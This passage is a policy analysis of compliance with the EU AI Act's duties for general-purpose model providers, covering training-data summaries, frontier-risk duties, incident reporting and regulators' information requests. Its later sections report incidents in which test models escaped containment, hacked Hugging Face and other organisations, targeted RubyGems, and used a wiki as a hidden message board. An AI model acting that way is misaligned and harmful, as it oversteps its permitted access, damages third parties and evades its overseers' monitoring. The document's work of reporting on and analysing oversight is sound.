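Downstream developers have a separate complaints channel under Article 89. It covers every duty in Articles 53 to 55, including the frontier-risk duties, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The developer must show that it qualifies, give reasons and identify itself. The Commission must let the developer comment before closing proceedings without a fine, but only if it opened them because of the developer's complaint.

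Filing a complaint also carries a commercial risk. PPC Land (2026) points out that the developer is accusing a provider it depends on, and that the provider can ask to see the file, which the European Commission keeps for ten years after closing it. The Commission's procedural rules reduce this risk a little, because the provider gets no access before the Commission issues preliminary findings, and its own staff see only versions without confidential information. A complaint about missing documentation for a particular product may still be easy to trace to the developer. A dissatisfied developer can often switch to another model instead, so an absence of complaints would be weak evidence that providers are giving developers what they need.

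Staff have the best view of a provider's internal work, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Contractors, shareholders and board members can also use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission launched the tool in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Anonymity also has limits, because if only five people worked on an evaluation, their employer will have few people to suspect.

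The last route is through the Act's scientific panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can, by simple majority, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. If a third of its members agree, it can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse. An alert concerns a risk, not a breach, so the panel could not use one to report a missing copyright policy.

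So far the panel has worked more as an adviser. After a special meeting in October 2026, it contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes these questions and the panel's plans for later work, but mentions no alert.

### Who would complain about each duty

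Staff can report a breach of any duty through the whistleblower tool, so the table covers only people outside the provider.

| Duty | Outsiders who could notice a breach | Their motive to complain | Formal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Almost nobody | Weak | Downstream developers, in theory |
| Information for downstream developers | Downstream developers | Strong, but they depend on the provider | Yes |
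| Copyright policy | Rights holders, if a provider ignores their notices | Strong | Only if they also build on the model |
| Training-data summary | Anyone | Strong for rights holders | Only if they also build on the model |
| Notification | Researchers who estimate training compute | Weak | Scientific panel |
| Model evaluation | Almost nobody | Weak | Downstream developers, in theory |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Researchers who find dangerous behaviour | Moderate | Downstream developers, or the panel if the risk is concrete |
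| Serious-incident reporting | Victims who can trace the harm to a model | Strong | Only if they also build on the model |
| Cybersecurity | Security researchers, or anyone after a leak | Moderate | Downstream developers |

Only the duty to inform downstream developers has a complainant who can notice a breach, has a reason to object and is entitled to complain. Rights holders are the natural complainants about the copyright policy and the training-data summary, but the Act gives them no formal way to complain. They can still write to the AI Office, approach journalists or sue under copyright law. A publisher that runs its own chatbot on a provider's model might also qualify as a downstream developer and could then complain about that provider's copyright policy.

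Downstream developers may complain about evaluation and security, but they cannot tell whether a provider skipped an evaluation or left its model weights poorly protected. Staff would know, but they could lose their jobs for reporting it. McCubbins and Schwartz's case for relying on complaints as alarms is also weaker here, because alarms work well when violations hurt people who then protest, while the frontier-risk duties are meant to prevent harm that has not happened yet.

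The first serious incidents became public because the companies themselves disclosed them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had said its models hacked three organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). By December both companies faced possible proceedings. If the Commission mainly pursues companies that disclose incidents, its cases will over-represent the more open companies, and others may disclose less.

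The AI Office can make up for missing complaints by monitoring providers itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* reproduces the Office's general power to do this, and its information requests of August 2026 were monitoring of this kind. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about the frontier-risk duties. But providers write their own answers, and they can describe an evaluation more favourably than it deserves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups also object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

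A forecaster can combine the two sources of detection. If they work independently:

chance that a breach comes to light = 1 − (1 − chance through a patrol) × (1 − chance through an alarm)

Suppose 30 providers each owe two duties, the training-data summary and cybersecurity, and six breach each duty, so true compliance is 80% for both. If a patrol has a 90% chance of finding a summary breach and an alarm has a 50% chance of revealing it, the AI Office learns of 95% of these breaches, or nearly all six. If both chances are 10% for a security breach, it learns of 19%, or about one. Counting only known breaches would put compliance at 81% for the summary and 96% for security. These chances are invented, but the direction of the error is not in much doubt, so a low count of known security breaches should not raise a forecast of security compliance by much. Even if staff became much more willing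 to report security breaches and the chance of an alarm rose to 50%, the AI Office would still miss nearly half of them.

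## Training-data summaries: the first AI Act duty outsiders have measured

Anyone can look for a training-data summary, so researchers could measure compliance without waiting for a complaint or an official investigation. A small team from Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and the Mozilla Foundation started searching in the months before the Commission could fine anyone for failing to publish one. The lab has kept counting summaries since, which allows a rough comparison of compliance before and after fines became possible.

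### Five documents in January

The AI Office published its template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The six-page form covers the provider and the model, the data sources, and how the provider processed the data, including how it respects copyright notices and removes illegal content. According to Slaughter and May, the provider must post the completed form on its own website and everywhere it distributes the model by the day the model reaches the EU market.

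OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models around the start of December. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprints what each company's documentation disclosed about training data. Each disclosure is a short paragraph, and OpenAI's is a single sentence naming public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers.

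*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the first systematic search for training-data summaries. The researchers used search engines and chatbots, and manually checked model pages, legal pages and technical reports. By mid-January 2026 they had found five documents. Four were labelled as summaries and came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. The fifth was an unlabelled "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template. The researchers had started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, but found nothing from those six companies.

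Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. Mistral did not reply. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, responds that well-funded companies should be able to complete a form that small teams had already completed. That is a fair point, but the form is easier for a small developer that trained on a few published datasets than for a company that has crawled much of the web and may face copyright claims.

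### The counts after enforcement began

| Date | Summaries found | Models listed as missing one | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | – |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The August figures come from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

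The fairest before-and-after comparison uses the six companies whose summaries the researchers looked for first. None had a summary in January, at least five had one by 7 August, and all six had one by December. The duty did not yet cover models released before August 2025, so some of the six may not have been required to have a summary in January, but OpenAI, Google and Mistral clearly were.

The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered. By early March, the duty had applied for seven months and the researchers still could not find a summary from a leading developer. The summaries appeared in the five months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, or just after. But companies may also have needed about a year to agree on what the form required. Everyone knew the enforcement date in advance, so companies would have aimed for August whether they needed the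 time or were waiting until they could be fined.

The fall from 66% to 63% does not show that compliance got worse. The August list had only 20 models, but more than 20 of the 46 on the December list came out before August 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sora 2. Part of the list's growth must therefore come from a wider search.

### Why 63% is a rough figure

Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, and at least 12 of those describe models it released before August 2025, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2. Summaries for these models are not due until August 2027. The lab leaves such models off its list of missing summaries, so counting them among the successes inflates the rate. Without the 12, the rate is 68 / (68 + 46), or 60%.

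The figure may also be too low, because Google publishes one document for a whole family of models. The tracker lists two Google summaries and 14 Google models without one. If the two documents covered all 14, the share found would be 94 / 126, or 75%. That share is too high, because the 14 include a video generator and several robotics models, but one or two of the Flash models might reasonably be covered by the document for a larger model in the same family.

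The same question arises with OpenAI, which published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that Sol might not need its own summary if it is built on Luna and differs little from it. But the lab planned to treat such models as separate in future, partly because it considers both to carry systemic risk. The December list of missing summaries still includes Sol, along with a third version, Terra.

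The researchers may have missed some summaries. They found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and OpenAI's summary was on a general help page about the AI Act. If the search found 90% of existing summaries, there are about 89, and the true share is 71%. A summary that is hard to find may still break the rule on where to publish it, so a forecaster has to decide in advance whether it counts.

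### Counting providers instead of models

The results differ when counted by provider. The tracker names 32 providers, and the following totals group its entries by where each provider is based. Hugging Face, headquartered in New York, counts as American.

| Base | Providers | With at least one summary | With none listed as missing | Summaries found | Models missing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
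| United States | 15 | 12 | 7 | 51 | 33 |
| Europe | 11 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| China | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Canada and Israel | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 32 | 28 | 19 | 80 | 46 |

88% of the listed providers have published at least one summary, but only 59% have no model listed as missing one. The four that have published none are IBM, the Italian company Almawave, and the American business-software companies WRITER and ServiceNow.

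The perfect Chinese score results from which providers the tracker lists. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and it named seven others that had recently released models: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi, Huawei and Moonshot. By December DeepSeek and Tencent had published summaries, as had ByteDance, which was not among the seven. The tracker omits the other five of those seven entirely. If all five owe a summary, only four of nine Chinese providers (44%) have published one, and the share of all providers with at least one falls to 28 of 37 (76%).

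Two of those seven companies (29%) published within four months, which gives a first, very rough estimate of a correction rate. The comparable rates were 42% for noyb's letters about cookie banners and 45% for the European sweep of travel websites. The Commission sent its requests for information during those four months. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports Henna Virkkunen's explanation that the requests went to developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders do not know whether all seven companies received one. If one more company had published, the rate would have been 43%.

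Signing the Code of Practice did not predict whether a company published summaries. IBM signed, but the tracker lists four IBM models, all without a summary. Meta refused to sign and xAI did not sign the Transparency chapter, yet the tracker lists three summaries for Meta and two for xAI, with none missing for either. Three companies are a small sample, but they are a reason to leave signatures out of a forecast for this duty.

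Anthropic has summaries for nine of its 15 models, or 60%. All nine are for newer models, starting with Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, while the six it lacks are for versions 4.1 to 4.6. The company seems to have made the summary a routine part of each release without going back to write the missing ones. If so, the chance that its next model will have a summary is much higher than 60%. The same cannot be assumed of Google, which lacks summaries for some recent models, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash.

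### How the researchers grade a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues wanted a grade for each document as well as a count. They broke the template into 242 metrics, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable, then multiplies the score by a weight for the metric's importance.

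Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, which measures how much the document discloses. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which measures whether someone such as a copyright holder could act on it. The researchers average the results within each of eight sections of the form, then across the sections, and convert the two scores into letter grades from A+ to F.

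A summary could lose marks while meeting every legal requirement, because the researchers scored the template's optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward providers that volunteered more information. The AI Office has not published a pass mark of its own. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that neither its explanatory notice nor its guidelines explain how to judge whether a summary is detailed enough.

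The method also favours models with simple training data. Bria AI trained only on licensed images, for which the template requires few details, and its summary scored 100% for transparency on six of the eight sections. A company that uses crawled pages, customer conversations and synthetic data has to complete many more fields and can lose marks on each. Part of the gap between small and large developers therefore comes from what they trained on.

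Small differences between grades should be treated with some caution. In the January assessment, SpeakLeash's model Bielik received 71% for usefulness and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 received 86%. Averaging the published section scores, which is the paper's stated method, gives about 83% for Bielik and 70% for SmolLM3, reversing their order. One person scored all five documents and a second checked the scores, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that an independent grader would have agreed. Phi-4's document comes last by a wide margin on either calculation, so the method does at least separate good summaries from very poor ones.

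### Small developers on top, large companies around C

By December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. Thirteen earned B+ or better for transparency, and they came from nine developers:

- Pleias, OpenLLM France, SpeakLeash, Domyn and Aleph Alpha
- the Swiss AI Initiative and Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs
- Hugging Face and Bria AI

None of the largest American or Chinese companies is among them.

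| Provider | Summaries found | Models missing one | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| ByteDance | 4 | 0 | C | D to D+ |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 | C+ | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | D+ | D+ |

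(The grades cover only the summaries the lab had assessed, which were eight of Microsoft's 20, eight of Anthropic's nine and six of OpenAI's seven.)

Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 received C or C+ for transparency, and 27 received D+ or lower for usefulness. How many comply in substance depends on the pass mark. If a summary needs at least a B+ on both scales, 10 of the 64 pass (16%). If a C on both is enough, 37 pass (58%). Multiplying by the 63% of models that have a summary at all gives:

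strict rate = 0.63 × 0.16 = 10% of models  
lenient rate = 0.63 × 0.58 = 37% of models

Audits of the platforms' moderation reports under the Digital Services Act had suggested that nearly all large firms would publish something and that about a quarter of the documents would fall short. The prediction about publication has held up well for the large AI providers. The estimate of a quarter looks too low on either pass mark, though the lab graded against a stricter standard than the legal requirements the auditors applied.

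The lab's August review gives examples of what the mediocre summaries leave out. Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. The archive grows with each crawl, so without the version nobody can look up whether a given page was in the training data. Under the template, providers should also list the websites they crawled themselves, but none had named specific sites. They should also give the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them, but some companies, including Mistral, had not done so.

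Other answers are so vague that they commit the company to very little. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a step to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did so for the model in question. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

### How much of this the template allows

Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own version of the template, argues that the AI Office's version allows vague answers. Open Future had asked for precise figures on the size and composition of each dataset, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges. The template also requires less detail about licensed data. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the template as a minimum that providers may choose to exceed.

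This explains some of the low grades for usefulness, but not the missing websites and crawler names, because the form has explicit fields for both. Open Future believes that all the large developers train on more or less the same public data, so it expected honest summaries to contain nearly identical lists of the most heavily crawled domains. If the lists were nearly identical, they would reveal no trade secrets, but outsiders cannot check this while the lists are missing.

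The AI Accountability Lab concludes, more harshly, that most providers are trying to "box-tick their way out" of the duty. The grades are consistent with that, but one would expect the same grades from cautious lawyers filling in a new form while copyright cases are pending. Of the four developers whose labelled summaries the researchers assessed in January, only the Swiss team had agreed to discuss the results when the paper was written. It accepted the criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary.

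The Commission has so far concentrated on companies that published nothing or did not answer. It has not said publicly that any published summary has too little detail. Until it does, forecasters should expect official assessments to be more lenient than the lab's. The AI Office could also tighten the template, which its notice allows it to revise, and summaries that pass today might then fail.

Even a better form might not achieve much. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare these rules to nutrition labels and argue that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that a list of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices and reasoning behind it. Both criticisms concern what disclosure achieves, so a company could comply fully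 with Article 53 without addressing either.

### California's version of the duty

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. Unlike the EU, California provides no template.

OpenAI and Anthropic posted documents about their training data under the Californian law in January, the same month Blankvoort and colleagues could find no EU summary from either company. That both could publish something when a law required it weakens the explanation that they were not ready in Europe. However, a short description in the company's own words takes less work than the EU form, and the European duty had no enforcer yet.

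xAI went to court at the end of December 2025 to stop the Californian law, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The company has nevertheless published two summaries under the EU's more detailed template, with grades close to those of its competitors.

### What can be measured about copyright policies

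Nobody has produced a comparable count for the copyright policy, because Article 53 does not require providers to publish it. The training-data summary gives some evidence, since its last section covers how the provider respected copyright holders' requests to reserve their works. The AI Accountability Lab found that providers rarely explain how they keep up with these requests, or what they do when a public dataset they used is taken down over a copyright complaint. A provider might still have a thorough internal policy that it describes badly.

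Signatories of the Code's Copyright chapter have committed to publish information about which crawlers they use and how these treat robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect. They must also notify rights holders automatically when this information changes. Outsiders can check whether signatories keep this commitment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office discussed it with them in July 2026. Three weeks later, the lab was still finding summaries without crawler names. A company could have published the names elsewhere, so the omission is a warning sign but doesn't establish a breach.

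The only other evidence comes from the Commission, which asked more than 30 companies in August how they comply with EU copyright rules. If Virkkunen's description fits all of them, each had either failed to publish a summary or ignored an informal question about copyright. The tracker names only 32 providers, most of which have published, so the Commission is probably supervising many companies that the tracker leaves out. Most of these are likely to be smaller and less well-known providers, and including them would probably bring the share that has published at least one summary below 88%.

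A recipient that ignores the request risks a second one and then a fine for not answering, so most will presumably send the Commission some account of their copyright policy. These accounts will show that the policies exist, but not whether providers follow them. Researchers could test that by setting up websites that refuse AI crawlers and logging which crawlers visit anyway, much as researchers in the cookie studies clicked "reject" and then looked for cookies.

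## Frontier-risk duties: what developers have done and what can be checked

Article 55 does not require companies to publish anything like the training-data summary, so outsiders have to judge compliance with the frontier-risk duties from documents that companies release for other reasons and from failures that become public.

### Who can see the evidence

| Evidence | Who can see it | What outsiders know so far |
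|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anyone, if the company publishes it | Most large American developers have published one |
| Report on a model's risks and test results | The AI Office, and the public if the company releases a version | No known count of reports filed |
| Quality of the tests | Company staff, and outside testers the company admits | Mostly what the company and its testers publish |
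| Protection of model weights | Company staff | Very little, unless somebody steals them |
| Serious-incident reports | The AI Office | OpenAI filed one and omitted another, and accounts of a third conflict |

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice commit to giving the AI Office a framework, which sets out how they will assess and limit risks, and a report on each model. They commit to publishing a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a signatory that has published nothing may still have kept its commitments.

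The AI Office can test a model itself, which is the only way for someone outside the company to check the quality of the company's tests without relying on its goodwill.

### Promises made to the White House

The best measurement of how well developers have kept frontier-safety promises predates the Act's duties. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect the weights of unreleased models, and nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

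The average score across all the commitments was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five therefore averaged about 54% (17 × 16 / 5), close to the overall average. The low average for protecting model weights comes mainly from companies for which the researchers found no public evidence.

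The 17% measures disclosure, so a forecaster should not use it as a compliance rate for the Act's cybersecurity duty. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences private, although a company could announce that it had passed an independent security audit without helping an attacker. The overall average is a little more useful, but it describes promises that no regulator could enforce.

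### Published frameworks and California's SB 53

By December 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with a published frontier safety policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The list includes Meta, which refused to sign the Code, but not Mistral, which signed it. A compliance rate cannot be calculated from this list, because some of the 12 may have no model above the Act's compute threshold, and companies missing from the list may have one.

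California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Its law SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the other developers most likely to be covered, were already on METR's list, so the law had little to do with the existence of their frameworks. Under SB 53, however, a company can now break the law by departing from its own policy.

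The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group argued that, under the framework, a model with this rating needed safeguards against acting contrary to its developers' intentions.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model also showed that it could work autonomously over long periods, and its tests and internal experts had found that this one did not.

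The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's rating. But whether there was a breach depends on a sentence that OpenAI wrote and on autonomy tests that OpenAI designed and judged. The allegation comes from a campaign group and is not an official finding, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as an established breach.

### The AI Office's first requests

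The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Some accounts give 29 August, including the summary of 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), but the article itself gives that as the day Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests. Euractiv's coverage rules out the later date, because on 26 August it was already reporting her statement that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

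Cornelißen quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that one set of requests concerned safety and security and the other copyright and transparency. According to Euractiv, the figure of more than 30 companies refers to the copyright and transparency requests. Virkkunen said only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, so 30 is the wrong denominator for calculating a compliance rate on the frontier-risk duties.

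The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how companies protect their models and the buildings and computers that house them. Virkkunen said the main concern was to stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. In remarks on 9 October she added the question of whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports.
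- **Outside evaluation.** The Commission asked how much access companies give to external testers and what they do with the recommendations they receive.
- **Monitoring.** The Commission asked how companies watch the use of a model after release. Its officials had already said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

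It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. 虎嗅网 names both among the August recipients, but by mid-September the Commission had not said whether either had received one. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, dates the requests to October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had confirmed them in an interview and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

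Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. That judgment is the closest thing to an official assessment of the companies' disclosures, but the documents are not public, and the AI Office may have found them insufficient because they left out details of the incidents rather than because the companies' safety work was poor.

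By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Outside evaluation may already be getting harder to obtain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The reports show that a company can withdraw voluntary access when it chooses, which is a reason not to treat past cooperation with testers as a permanent safeguard. They do not show that access ended for good, and the EU's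 Act does not require either company to give the British institute a model.

### Incidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which models under test reached the systems of Hugging Face and three other organisations. These incidents are the first evidence of how developers handle the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) points out that OpenAI also notified the AI Office. Both accounts can be right if the blog post came first. To judge whether the notification was late, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI discovered the incident and when it told the AI Office. The Code is more precise than the Act about timing, since signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach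 within five days of learning that their model was involved.

On 11 September outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report of this second incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

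Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. But Cornelißen, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) gives the same account. Cornelißen and Hennis probably rely on the same statement by Regnier, so neither independently confirms the other. Both are still more specific than Euractiv's passing remark, which might describe the situation before OpenAI filed the report.

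OpenAI therefore reported either one or two of the three incidents:

share of known incidents reported = 1/3 or 2/3 = 33% or 67%

Neither figure is a compliance rate, because the Act requires reports only of serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hennis argues that the wiki is hard to fit into any of these. If the Hugging Face incident was the only serious one, OpenAI reported everything it had to, and the rate is 100%. New York's law on hiring algorithms has the same problem.

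A company that is unsure whether an incident is serious has some reason to report it anyway. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission says the same in its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Hennis also points out that the Code covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks, and reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. An incident too minor to report can still create work for the company, though only the company and the AI Office would know whether that work was done.

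The RubyGems case took about four months to become public, and outsiders revealed it, which suggests that other incidents may remain undiscovered. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission's scientific panel was also concerned that many incidents may go unreported. If OpenAI had three more unknown incidents, the share of its incidents that it reported would fall from 33–67% to 17–33%.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

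The dispute over these incidents begins with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. 虎嗅网 connects this exclusion to two other definitions. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, the three definitions suggest that the chapter does not cover a model still in the laboratory and that its developer owes no duties for it.

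Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He also thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped during a test.

An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison sensibly explains why somebody should regulate such incidents, but the Act's definitions depend on what the company has done with the model, and an escape does not obviously count as placing the model on the market.

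The Commission has a second argument that stays closer to the text. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the "development" of systemic-risk models, as well as their release and use. A company that already sells such a model is plainly a provider, so the Commission could argue that the company's duty covers how it develops and tests models. The obvious counterargument is that Article 55 still refers to general-purpose models, and the definition of those excludes models in research.

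The result may depend on which models took part. Euronews describes the incidents as happening before the models reached the EU market, but Stan reported in July that the two OpenAI models included Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU at the time, an exemption for research before release would be hard to apply to Sol. The Commission's case would be weaker if the next incident involved only an unreleased model. Herbosch likewise concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

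Only the EU's courts can settle the question, so a forecaster should treat it as a separate step from the opening of a case, which would show only that the Commission thinks it has an argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Commission opens a case, has a 50% chance of winning the argument about scope and, if it wins, has a 60% chance of proving that the risk assessment was inadequate. The chance of a finding that survives in court is then 30%.

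SB 53 addresses unreleased models a little more directly. Its main disclosure duties also begin at deployment, but it requires developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. 虎嗅网 expects other laws to move in this direction and notes that development itself now triggers regulation in Illinois.

### How far the older record carries over

There is no long record of AI incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made such reporting compulsory by July 2025. A forecaster therefore has to start with rates from data protection and platform law, then decide whether AI developers are likely to do better or worse.

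Frontier developers are few and the regulator talks to them directly, which is one reason to expect better compliance. In the UK cookie campaign, contact with the regulator was followed by correction in 96% of cases. Raising a forecast for this reason makes sense only if it starts from the GDPR, whose regulators supervise millions of organisations. The estimate of 30% to 68% comes from the very large platforms, which are also few and in regular contact with the Commission, yet the Commission has issued findings against about a third of them over their risk work. That estimate already includes any benefit from direct contact, so raising it would count the benefit twice.

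Existing safety teams are a better reason to forecast compliance above the platform rates. Many platforms wrote their first systemic-risk assessments because the DSA required them. Before the AI Act's duties applied, several AI developers already had staff testing models for dangerous capabilities and had published policies on how to respond to the results. For these companies, compliance partly means documenting work they already do. This doesn't apply to a developer that recently crossed the compute threshold and has no such team.

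Reputation also gives developers a reason to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their most serious known incidents themselves. Euractiv reported that in September the heads of several leading laboratories agreed to strengthen their safety efforts, and that OpenAI announced an internal system for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases of models behaving unexpectedly. All this happened under intense public attention, and reputation is a weaker incentive when a company expects that nobody will find out. The RubyGems case became public without OpenAI disclosing it.

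The standards, however, are vague. A company that has to show its cybersecurity is "adequate" can usually find an expert to say so. Under the DSA, vague standards led auditors to check procedures more than results. The Code is more detailed than the DSA was at the same stage, which should help, but many of its measures still leave the decisive judgement to the company.

Developers also write their own risk thresholds and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that it announced the change and met other conditions. The following month Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it released the first model it applied that standard to. Each change may have been reasonable, since a standard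 written years earlier can be unrealistic, and both companies published their changes. But a company that changes a threshold before reaching it will appear to have complied with its framework throughout, so forecasting questions should specify the version of the framework.

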